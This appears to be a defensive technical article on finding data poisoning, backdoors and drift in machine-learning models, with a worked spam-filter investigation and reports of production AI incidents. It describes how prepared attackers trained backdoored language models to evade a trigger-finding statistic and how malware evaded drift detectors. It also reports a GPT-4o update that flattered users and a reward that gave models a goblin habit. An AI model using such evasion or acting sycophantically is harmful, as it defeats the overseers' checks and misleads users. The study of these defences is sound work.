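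The program identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which had six different triggers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. By the formula for small samples, the miss rate is at most about 19%. Khilar then trained eight more models, taking the program's statistic into account, and the program identified none of their triggers. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

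The 19% limit failed because it holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. The eight models cover only two triggers, and none of the models in the main tests had more than about half a billion parameters, so nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. But the experiment shows that an alarm with a perfect score against unprepared attackers can fail completely against prepared ones.

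### Attacks on drift detectors

An attacker may want to avoid a drift alarm or to set it off. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two types of attack on models that learn from a stream of data. One is the instance-based attack, in which the attacker adds scattered examples with wrong labels or altered features. These examples seldom set off a drift alarm, but they can slow down or exaggerate the model's adjustment to a real change. Outlier filters may catch them if there are only a few.

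In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, such as a stream of emails that looks like a new line of business. Outlier filters don't catch these examples because they resemble each other. The attacker needs to know the real data well, but can do more harm. The false pattern can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, or cancel out a real change so that the model never adjusts to it.

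Slow changes are a problem for most alarms. A rolling reference moves along with them, and CUSUM takes a long time to detect a small shift. A small shift can therefore do more damage before it is detected than a large one. Suppose an attack makes the spam filter misplace an extra 200 of its 10,000 daily emails, which is one standard deviation of the daily block rate. CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects this after 10.4 days on average, by which time the filter has misplaced about 2,100 extra emails. If the filter misplaces only 50 extra emails a day, detection takes 139 days on average and the total is about 7,000. The firm should therefore estimate how much damage each size of shift could do before the alarm fires, and choose the allowance and limit accordingly.

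A contaminated reference set can disable an alarm from the start. Suppose the adapter site sets its threshold at the highest value among 50 adapters that it believes are clean. If one of them is poisoned and has a very high value, the alarm will miss every poisoned adapter below that value. Using the second-highest value protects against one such mistake, but if all 50 adapters are clean, it raises the expected false alarm rate from about 2% to 4%.

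A detector that learns from the data stream can also learn from poisoned examples that an attacker inserts. Korycki and Krawczyk propose such a detector, a small neural network that compresses each example and then tries to reconstruct it. The detector averages the reconstruction error (the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and the reconstruction) over each batch and looks for a trend. To limit the effect of poison, they changed how the network learns from corrupted examples, and they report that it was highly robust. They measure robustness by how performance changes as the amount of poison rises. Poison designed against this particular detector would be a harder test.

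An attacker can provoke false alarms to waste the firm's staff time and computing power. If alarms trigger retraining automatically, the firm can end up replacing a good model with a bad one. False alarms can also use up the firm's labelling capacity. Suppose the firm labels 200 emails a week and always chooses the most unusual ones. If an attacker's emails fill 150 of those places, only 50 remain for everything else, even if the reviewers recognise every malicious email. A random sample is much harder to crowd out, because an attacker who sends 1% of the firm's incoming mail would take about two of the 200 places. The firm should choose some of the emails it labels at random and require someone to approve any retraining that follows an alarm.

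### Malware that has to pass two checks

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a drift detector and a malware classifier together. The classifier labels programs as malware or harmless. The detector ranks the programs by how far they have drifted from the training data, and analysts inspect the top 500. Those 500 made up 8% of the test month's programs in the Windows data and 12% in the Android data. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware as harmless and the detector leaves it out of the top 500.

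Bigger changes to the malware worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, the success rate rose from about 78% with small changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest. When a detector called CADE was added, making the changes larger beyond a certain size lowered the rate of success against both the classifier and CADE.

CADE converts each program to a short list of numbers and measures its distance d from the centre of each class. Its anomaly score for a class is

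|d − m| / (b × m)

where m is the median distance of that class's training examples and b is a constant. A program counts as drifting if its score is high for every class. The most heavily changed malware looked harmless to the classifier but unlike any program in the training data, so CADE flagged it. Attackers who had prepared only for the classifier lost more of their success than those who had prepared for the detector.

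More poison in the training data could also reduce joint success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CADE's need to reconstruct each example, which leaves too little room near the centre of the harmless class for many poisoned examples, so the triggered malware ends up further away. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The malware was further from the centre with the most poison than with the least in 7 of 12 comparisons, but closer in the other 5.

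An extra detector adds little protection if it relies on the same information as the model it is meant to check. Transcendent, the other detector in the study, measures how far a program is from the boundary between the classes, so malware far on the harmless side can seem typical, however strange it is otherwise. On the Windows data, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal representation of the programs than when it used a separately trained one.

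### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The attackers described so far defeat a particular alarm. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker could defeat every possible test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by editing a few details.

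A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. Against an undetectable backdoor, every efficient test has a catch rate almost equal to its false alarm rate, so it does almost no better than flagging models at random.

They proved this for two situations. If the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The bank can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only classifiers trained on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave functions of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random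 units. For both kinds of model, the company has to control the random numbers used in training.

The proofs that cover a bank with access to the weights rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard. One is Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy variables. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the proofs that rely on it would lose their guarantee.

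Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of these constructions, anyone without the key could efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly, so the backdoor gave the company no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and is undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. But it requires a fixed first layer of random weights, later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and whole-number inputs. It also has a narrower effect, which is to let its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

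If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the best possible test's catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, that limit is about 10 percentage points, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch at most about 15% of the backdoored models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the Sparse PCA argument to pre-trained image classifiers. The clean models in its proof have random noise added to their weights, and it proves that a tester can't distinguish this noise from noise that hides a backdoor. A firm with a trusted hash of the original file would still detect the change.

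| Work | What the tester has | Models covered | Undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer of random units | Hard lattice problems, Sparse PCA |
| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Weights | Trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA |
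| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No hardness assumption |

None of the three results for testers who have the model's weights covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work that extends the idea to some language models, but they consider it far from practical.

### Attackers who can only poison data

In all these proofs, the attacker builds the model or controls part of its training. Someone who sends poisoned emails to a spam filter has much less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but practically impossible to reconstruct.

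Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with 1,000 examples, each labelled according to a secret rule that decides what counts as a trigger. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 comparable examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, training won't install the backdoor.

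Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and in the easy case the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's copy with 85–93%. In the hard case, the trigger was a rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides scored close to chance (50%), although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word choice gave similar results, with the two sides never more than 2 points apart on average.

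The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing a backdoor. Reconstruction requires examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and a firm that doesn't suspect an attack has none. Kaneko also tried to find examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well for triggers that required up to eight separate phrases at once, but most runs failed at ten. The search had a large advantage because it was given the malicious response to look for.

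The argument also doesn't apply if information about the trigger reaches the model through anything except the labels. It doesn't cover Khilar's eight evasive models, because their trainer controlled the training procedure as well as the data. For the firm, this makes an adapter from a stranger more dangerous than poisoned mail, because the stranger could have controlled every step of the training, while the sender of an email controls only the email.

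### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how a defender can decide whether a given input is the trigger, which is an easier task than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses an original model, and the trigger is then picked at random. The attacker builds a backdoored model that disagrees with the original on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender gets either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

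Defence is possible only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored models could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which answer was correct.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the family of models. This is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of two labels. For example, a rule that marks every email above some length as spam has d = 1. It can label any single email either way, but it can never mark a short email as spam and a longer one as legitimate.

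The defender wins by learning from the suspect model itself. It collects the model's answers on a small sample of ordinary inputs and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious one. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the model's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because it is less likely to affect the samples. If d is 1,000 and the two models differ on one input in a million, d × ε is only 0.001. If they differ on one input in 100, d × ε is 10 and the guarantee is useless.

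Large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so the formula guarantees little for a language model unless its backdoor is extremely rare. Limited computing power makes defence harder still. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any family of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the family of all reasonably small logic circuits, which includes deliberately scrambled programs.

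### How well the defences hold up

One defence is a reference dataset that outsiders can't influence, such as emails that the firm's own staff wrote and labelled. FLTrust, which uses trusted data this way, withstood an attack designed for it, though only in a test where every contributor had the same mixture of data.

The attacker should also be unable to influence which parts of the model are examined. Khilar tried three rules that used the suspect model's weights to decide which layers to read. Prepared attackers defeated two of them. The third withstood an attack that had defeated another rule, but Khilar expects it to fail if that attack runs two to four times as long as the longest version tested. Reading a fixed set of layers worked better, recovering the trigger from 12 of 14 models whose attackers had avoided some of those layers, but it failed on all 16 models subjected to a more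 thorough version of the attack.

Keeping the alarm secret offers limited protection. The attackers in the malware study had no access to the classifier or the detector and knew only 10% of the training data, yet they fooled the classifier almost every time with their largest changes. Varying the statistic that the alarm checks should help more. Suppose the firm has five statistics, the attacker has prepared for three, and either of the other two would catch the attack. If the firm picks one of the five at random for each check, it has an 87% chance of catching the attack within four checks. Varying the statistic doesn't help if the attacker has prepared for all five.

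A different statistic might have caught Khilar's evasive models. In all eight, the trigger still had the highest score in at least one layer, though not overall, so a program that listed the top token from every layer would have included it. But Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause, and an attacker could prepare for the list too. Adjusting the overall score for how much each layer normally varies reduced the number of ordinary triggers the program recovered from all 8 to 3.

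Tests with prepared attackers give better support for using independent kinds of evidence. CADE made large changes to malware less successful, even for attackers who had prepared for that type of detector. Khilar's evasive backdoors also remained fully active, so a behavioural test that happened to include the trigger would have exposed them. Neither study included an attacker who had prepared for both weight statistics and behavioural tests.

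Limits on how much each source can contribute are easy to set but mostly untested in this setting. If the firm lets each sender contribute at most 20 emails to a training set, the dictionary attack with 101 emails needs six senders instead of one. This helps only if new senders are hard to create, so the firm should apply the limit to something hard to obtain, such as an established account. The limit should be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage of the training set, because 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Yang and colleagues did not test such limits, and in their poisoning experiments every new training example came from the attacker.

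Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that don't depend on detection. A customer who outsources training could supply the random numbers it uses and demand a cryptographic proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. This only suits customers who need computing power and don't rely on the provider to design the training. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor if the customer knows how large the attacker's edits can be, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

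Further training on clean data, the simplest remedy, doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it, and in Khilar's experiments ordinary backdoors still worked 99% of the time after one extra pass over clean data.

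## Investigating an alarm: drift, fault or attack

An alarm shows that something differs from the reference, but the right response depends on the cause. The firm should first save the evidence and stop automatic retraining, then work through these checks in order:

| Check | Result that favours drift | Result that favours a fault | Result that favours an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | All match | A mismatch after an update that someone forgot to log | A mismatch that no update explains |
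| Recent releases and hardware | The change began gradually, or with a change in the business | It began with a release, an upgrade or a new server | It began with an unexplained login or a new data source |
| Breakdown by source and user group | It follows a real event, such as a new office | It follows one server or data feed | It follows a few senders, or benefits one outsider |
| Old model on the old probe set | Same results as before | Different results, if the fault is in the surrounding software or hardware | Same results as before |
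| Old model on current data | More errors than before | No more errors than before, if the fault is in the new model | No more errors than before |
| Retraining without the suspect batch | No improvement | Improvement, if the batch was broken | Improvement, unless the poison is a backdoor |

Faults and attacks often look the same in the data because the data don't record intent. To tell them apart, the firm usually needs to check access logs and talk to the people who made the changes.

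### Saving the evidence

Suppose each of the firm's ten offices receives 1,000 emails a day, half of them spam. Every Sunday night, the firm trains a new spam filter from scratch on the past week's mail. On Monday 7 September, the share of mail that the filter blocks falls from 50% to 46% and stays there, so 400 more emails a day reach the staff. The fall is two standard deviations, so the CUSUM alarm described earlier, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, fires on Thursday.

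Restarting the server would erase the copy of the filter in memory, so the firm saves and hashes this copy first. It then saves the week's training mail with its labels, the code, settings and random seed, and the access logs, which many systems overwrite after a few weeks.

Next the firm switches off Sunday's retraining, which might use more bad data. It also stops updating its rolling references, which would otherwise absorb the drop. If the extra spam is doing harm, the firm can put the previous filter back into service without first knowing the cause, because this step is easy to reverse.

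The new filter's hashes, in memory and on disk, match those from its release, so nobody has edited or swapped the file since Sunday night. The training data could still have been bad.

### Finding where the change began

The block rate fell on the first day of a new release, which makes the release an obvious possible cause. The new filter was trained on mail that arrived between 31 August and 6 September, so the firm also has to look for changes going back to at least 31 August. It finds three: the Leeds office upgraded its mail server on 30 August, an engineer replaced one of the two filter servers on 5 September, and the new filter went live the next night.

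The firm can easily check the new filter server by sending the same emails through it and the old one. The two servers give identical scores, so the new one probably did not cause the alarm.

A breakdown by office narrows the search. Leeds used to block 500 emails a day and now blocks 140. The other nine offices together went from 4,500 to 4,460, so Leeds accounts for 360 of the 400 extra emails. The remaining 40 all belong to one campaign of fake invoices containing the phrase "ref. QX-17".

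The firm should confirm such a pattern on another day's mail, because splitting the data into many groups is another way of running many tests at once. Here, Friday's mail shows the same pattern.

The breakdown doesn't yet show the cause. Leeds may have a broken data feed, someone there may be tampering with the labels, or its business may have changed.

### Replaying mail on the old and new filters

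The firm's probe set contains 1,000 old spam emails, 100 from each office. The previous filter blocks 960 of them, the same ones it blocked on the day it was released, so the software around the filter still works. The new filter blocks 891. The 69 emails that only the new filter lets through all came from Leeds, where the number blocked has fallen from 96 to 27.

The firm then runs Monday's 10,000 emails through both filters. The new filter blocks 4,600, and the previous one blocks 5,000, its usual share. The previous filter's steady rate suggests that the incoming mail hasn't changed much, but it doesn't rule out concept drift. If Leeds had started trading in medicines, the previous filter would still block emails about pills, and the new one might be right to deliver them.

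To find out which filter is right, someone reads 50 emails chosen at random from the 400 on which the filters disagree. Of these, 49 are spam, so the new filter is wrong about those 49. Reading only the disagreements saves a lot of work, because a random sample of 50 from all the mail would contain only about two disagreements.

A firm that uses a language model has to run each replay many times. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and each replay is equally likely to hit it, the firm needs about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

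### Retraining without the suspect batch

The firm now retrains the filter on the same week's mail with and without the 7,000 emails from Leeds. With them, it again gets 891 correct answers on the probe spam, so the saved data and settings reproduce the problem. Without them, it gets 953. As a control, the firm also leaves out each other office's emails in turn, and the number of correct answers never changes by more than three.

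The saved labels explain the difference. The Leeds server normally sends the training script a list of that office's spam, and the script labels all other mail legitimate. Since the upgrade, the script has read the list as empty, so it has labelled all 7,000 emails legitimate, including about 3,500 spam emails. An engineer installs the same upgrade on a test server and gets another empty list. This is strong evidence for a fault, because it explains the labels without an attacker.

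Comparing models trained with and without some data is also the basis of the alarm described at the start, which screened emails before they entered the training set. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call it "reject on negative impact", or RONI. The impact of a batch B is

impact(B) = correct answers without B − correct answers with B

on a trusted set of examples. The firm rejects the batch if its impact exceeds a threshold. The Leeds batch has an impact of 953 − 891 = 62, compared with at most 3 for any other office.

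The test takes much more computation when the batches are small. Nelson and colleagues tested single emails, using filters trained on only 20 messages so that one email could make a visible difference, and repeated each test five times. To do the same for 70,000 emails a week, the firm would have to train at least 350,000 small filters. That's feasible for SpamBayes, which scores words from counts of the spam and legitimate emails that contain them, so removing an email only means subtracting its words from the counts. If the filter were a neural network that took an hour to train, retraining it once without each email would take about eight years, while retraining it once without each of ten offices' emails would take ten hours.

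*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) also argues that removing suspicious examples, in general, scales poorly because of the extra computation. A large system can test whole sources first and then split only the suspicious ones into smaller batches.

### What the retraining test misses

The fake invoices show a more serious weakness. During the training week, 300 of them were emailed, all to Leeds, and the script labelled every one legitimate. From Monday, they went to all ten offices, and the new filter delivered them at each one. The phrase "ref. QX-17" now works like a backdoor trigger.

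Suppose the firm corrects the labels of all the other Leeds spam but overlooks these 300 emails. The retrained filter blocks 960 of the 1,000 probe emails, the same number as a filter trained without the 300. Their measured impact is zero because the probe set is older than the campaign and contains no email with the phrase. The firm could expose the problem by adding 20 of the fake invoices to the probe set, but only if it already knew about them.

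RONI therefore works best against attacks that make a model worse in general. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, lists it among defences against indiscriminate attacks, not among those against backdoors or targeted attacks. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most poisoned examples whose negative impact was low, and that attackers could design examples to exploit this. A version that checks the attacker's chosen targets found more poisoned examples, but it also missed most of the low-impact ones, and it only works if the defender knows the targets.

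The threshold also depends on how much poison is present. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports the best results from starting with a high threshold, which removes the most harmful examples, and then lowering it as the training set became cleaner.

The test can also miss poison spread over several batches. If an attacker plants 500 documents, half in each of two batches, removing either batch leaves 250. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a simple gibberish backdoor, so both retrained models would still have the backdoor, and removing either batch would seem to make no difference.

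It is unclear whether the invoice campaign was an attack on the filter. An outsider could not have seen that the Leeds labels were wrong, and spammers often try one office before writing to the rest. But somebody with access to the Leeds server could have noticed the empty list and used it. The firm should check who logged in that week and, if it finds nothing unusual, record the question as unresolved.

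### Drift signals don't point to the poison

A firm whose filter learns continuously might hope to find poison quickly by checking the examples that arrived when a drift detector fired. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested whether such signals coincide with poison. They trained five kinds of model to detect intrusions in a stream of network traffic from household and other connected devices. In separate experiments, they either gave some examples the wrong label or kept the label and added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range.

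They used three drift detectors but concentrated on EDDM, which monitors the distance between errors, because it fired most often. When they poisoned examples by changing labels, none of EDDM's signals coincided with a poisoned example. When they poisoned 40% of the examples with noise, one model produced 24 signals, one of which coincided with a poisoned example.

The number of signals was no better as a guide. These are the counts for ordinary training with different shares of changed labels:

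| Model | 0% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Three of the five models produced at least as many signals without poison as with it. The two Hoeffding trees had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8% at both 0% and 40% poison, which is what a model would score by giving every example the most common label. If the trees did this, the poison didn't change their answers, so EDDM had nothing to detect.

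The lack of matches is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Nwokoye and colleagues changed every label, every signal in the training stream should have matched a poisoned example, but they report no matches there either. With 40% of examples poisoned, 24 randomly placed signals would produce about ten matches, instead of one. They may have compared signals from one part of the data with poison in another.

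Matching exact examples is a very strict test, because EDDM needs a series of errors before it signals drift. An investigator would do better to examine all the data from a period before the signal. The study used one dataset, without repeated runs or significance tests, so it can't establish how often drift detectors react to poisoning. The researchers warn against treating a drift signal as proof of an attack.

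### Rolling back, quarantining or accepting

The firm now has to choose a lasting response. If the cause had been drift that the new filter handled correctly, the firm could accept the change, update its frozen reference and record why. In that case, going back to an old filter would make matters worse, because it would not have been trained on the new kind of mail.

The firm keeps the previous filter in service and quarantines the Leeds batch, keeping it for the investigation but not training on it. It repairs the script, corrects the labels and trains a new filter without the 300 fake invoices. It also adds some of those invoices to the probe set as known spam, and sets an alarm on each office's share of spam labels. That alarm would have caught the fault before Sunday's training.

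AWS advises looking for losses in specific areas when comparing a new model with earlier ones. The new filter lost 7 percentage points on the complete probe set but 69 on the Leeds emails.

If the firm suspects a backdoor, it should go back to a version from before the first suspect data arrived, which may be older than the previous release. It could instead train the suspect model further on clean data, but this is risky.

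Li and colleagues, who found that updates on clean data removed backdoors from their image classifiers, also studied what made the backdoors last. Backdoors planted during the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update. Stronger drift in the new data made backdoors fade faster. More poisoned data made a backdoor last longer up to a point, beyond which adding more made it fade sooner.

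The step size of the updates, known as the learning rate, made a large difference. A constant high rate removed the backdoors quickly but cut accuracy from 99% to 91% on handwritten digits and from 92% to 60% on small photographs. A rate that rose to the same height and then fell kept accuracy at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs, and in most cases the backdoors did not survive a single update. But Li and colleagues counted a backdoor as surviving only while it worked more than half the time, so one they counted as removed could still be useful to an attacker, such as a spammer whose phrase gets 40% of his emails through.

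Newer results for language models are less encouraging. Hu and colleagues and Khilar each planted backdoors that survived further clean training. These studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training, so they don't show that Li and colleagues were wrong about image classifiers.

Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Some trigger-inversion scanners rely on a real trigger working almost every time, but after some clean updates it may work only half the time. When Li and colleagues lowered one scanner's required success rate to 50%, the average clean model scored 2.27, above the usual alarm threshold of 2. The firm should therefore scan the saved copy of the suspect model, not a version it has already tried to repair.

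### How real problems came to light

Four incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show how such investigations go in practice. The companies' own reports are the main source for all four, and outsiders can check only part of these accounts. In the reports, the companies don't attribute any of the incidents to an attacker.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the infrastructure bugs mentioned earlier. The company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation until late that month, when Anthropic opened an investigation.

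One bug at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It started on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug much worse. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. An investigator who checked only the changes made that day would have found the traffic change but missed the original bug. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to every platform in the middle of the month. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the whole incident as resolved on 17 September.

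The same bug shows how an average can hide a serious problem. Once the wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-up requests too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. This also makes replays unreliable, because if an investigator's first request goes to a correct server, later ones may go there too.

Another bug, in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most likely next word. The same prompt could work one time and fail the next, and the bug's effects could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users had not reported them. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

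OpenAI found its problem much faster. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and knew by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

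OpenAI had tested the update on standard question sets and in a trial with a few users, and both looked good. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. Those results were a weak check on flattery, because people often like being flattered. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. A measure that helped cause a problem is unlikely to reveal it, so a firm should keep at least some of its monitoring data out of training.

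In spring 2026, Anthropic had another series of complaints, this time about its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
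| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The Claude API, which other companies' software uses, was unaffected, so probes sent through it would have missed the problem. The firm should run its probes through the same product its staff use.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different versions from the public one. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

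The company found the effect of the writing instruction much as the firm found its bad batch. Engineers removed lines from the instructions, ran a broader set of evaluations and saw a 3% drop on one of those evaluations. The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of problem because the company made it deliberately, to save time. The company accepted the slightly worse results its tests had shown, but its users did not.

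One user, Stella Laurenzo, produced more systematic evidence. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but her method is useful to any customer who keeps logs, because counting actions such as file reads and edits doesn't require access to the model's weights or judging the quality of each answer.

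The last incident, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), took months to explain. ChatGPT's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone, a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues investigating the complaints to check for them too. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the model's release, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

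OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious the following year. The first real clue came from a breakdown by user group. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. "Nerdy" responses were therefore about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as other responses. The company then compared training outputs with and without creature words and found that the reward for sounding nerdy was usually higher for outputs with them.

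The breakdown showed where the habit was strongest but not how far it had spread. Mentions also rose in outputs without the Nerdy instructions, probably because OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit there.
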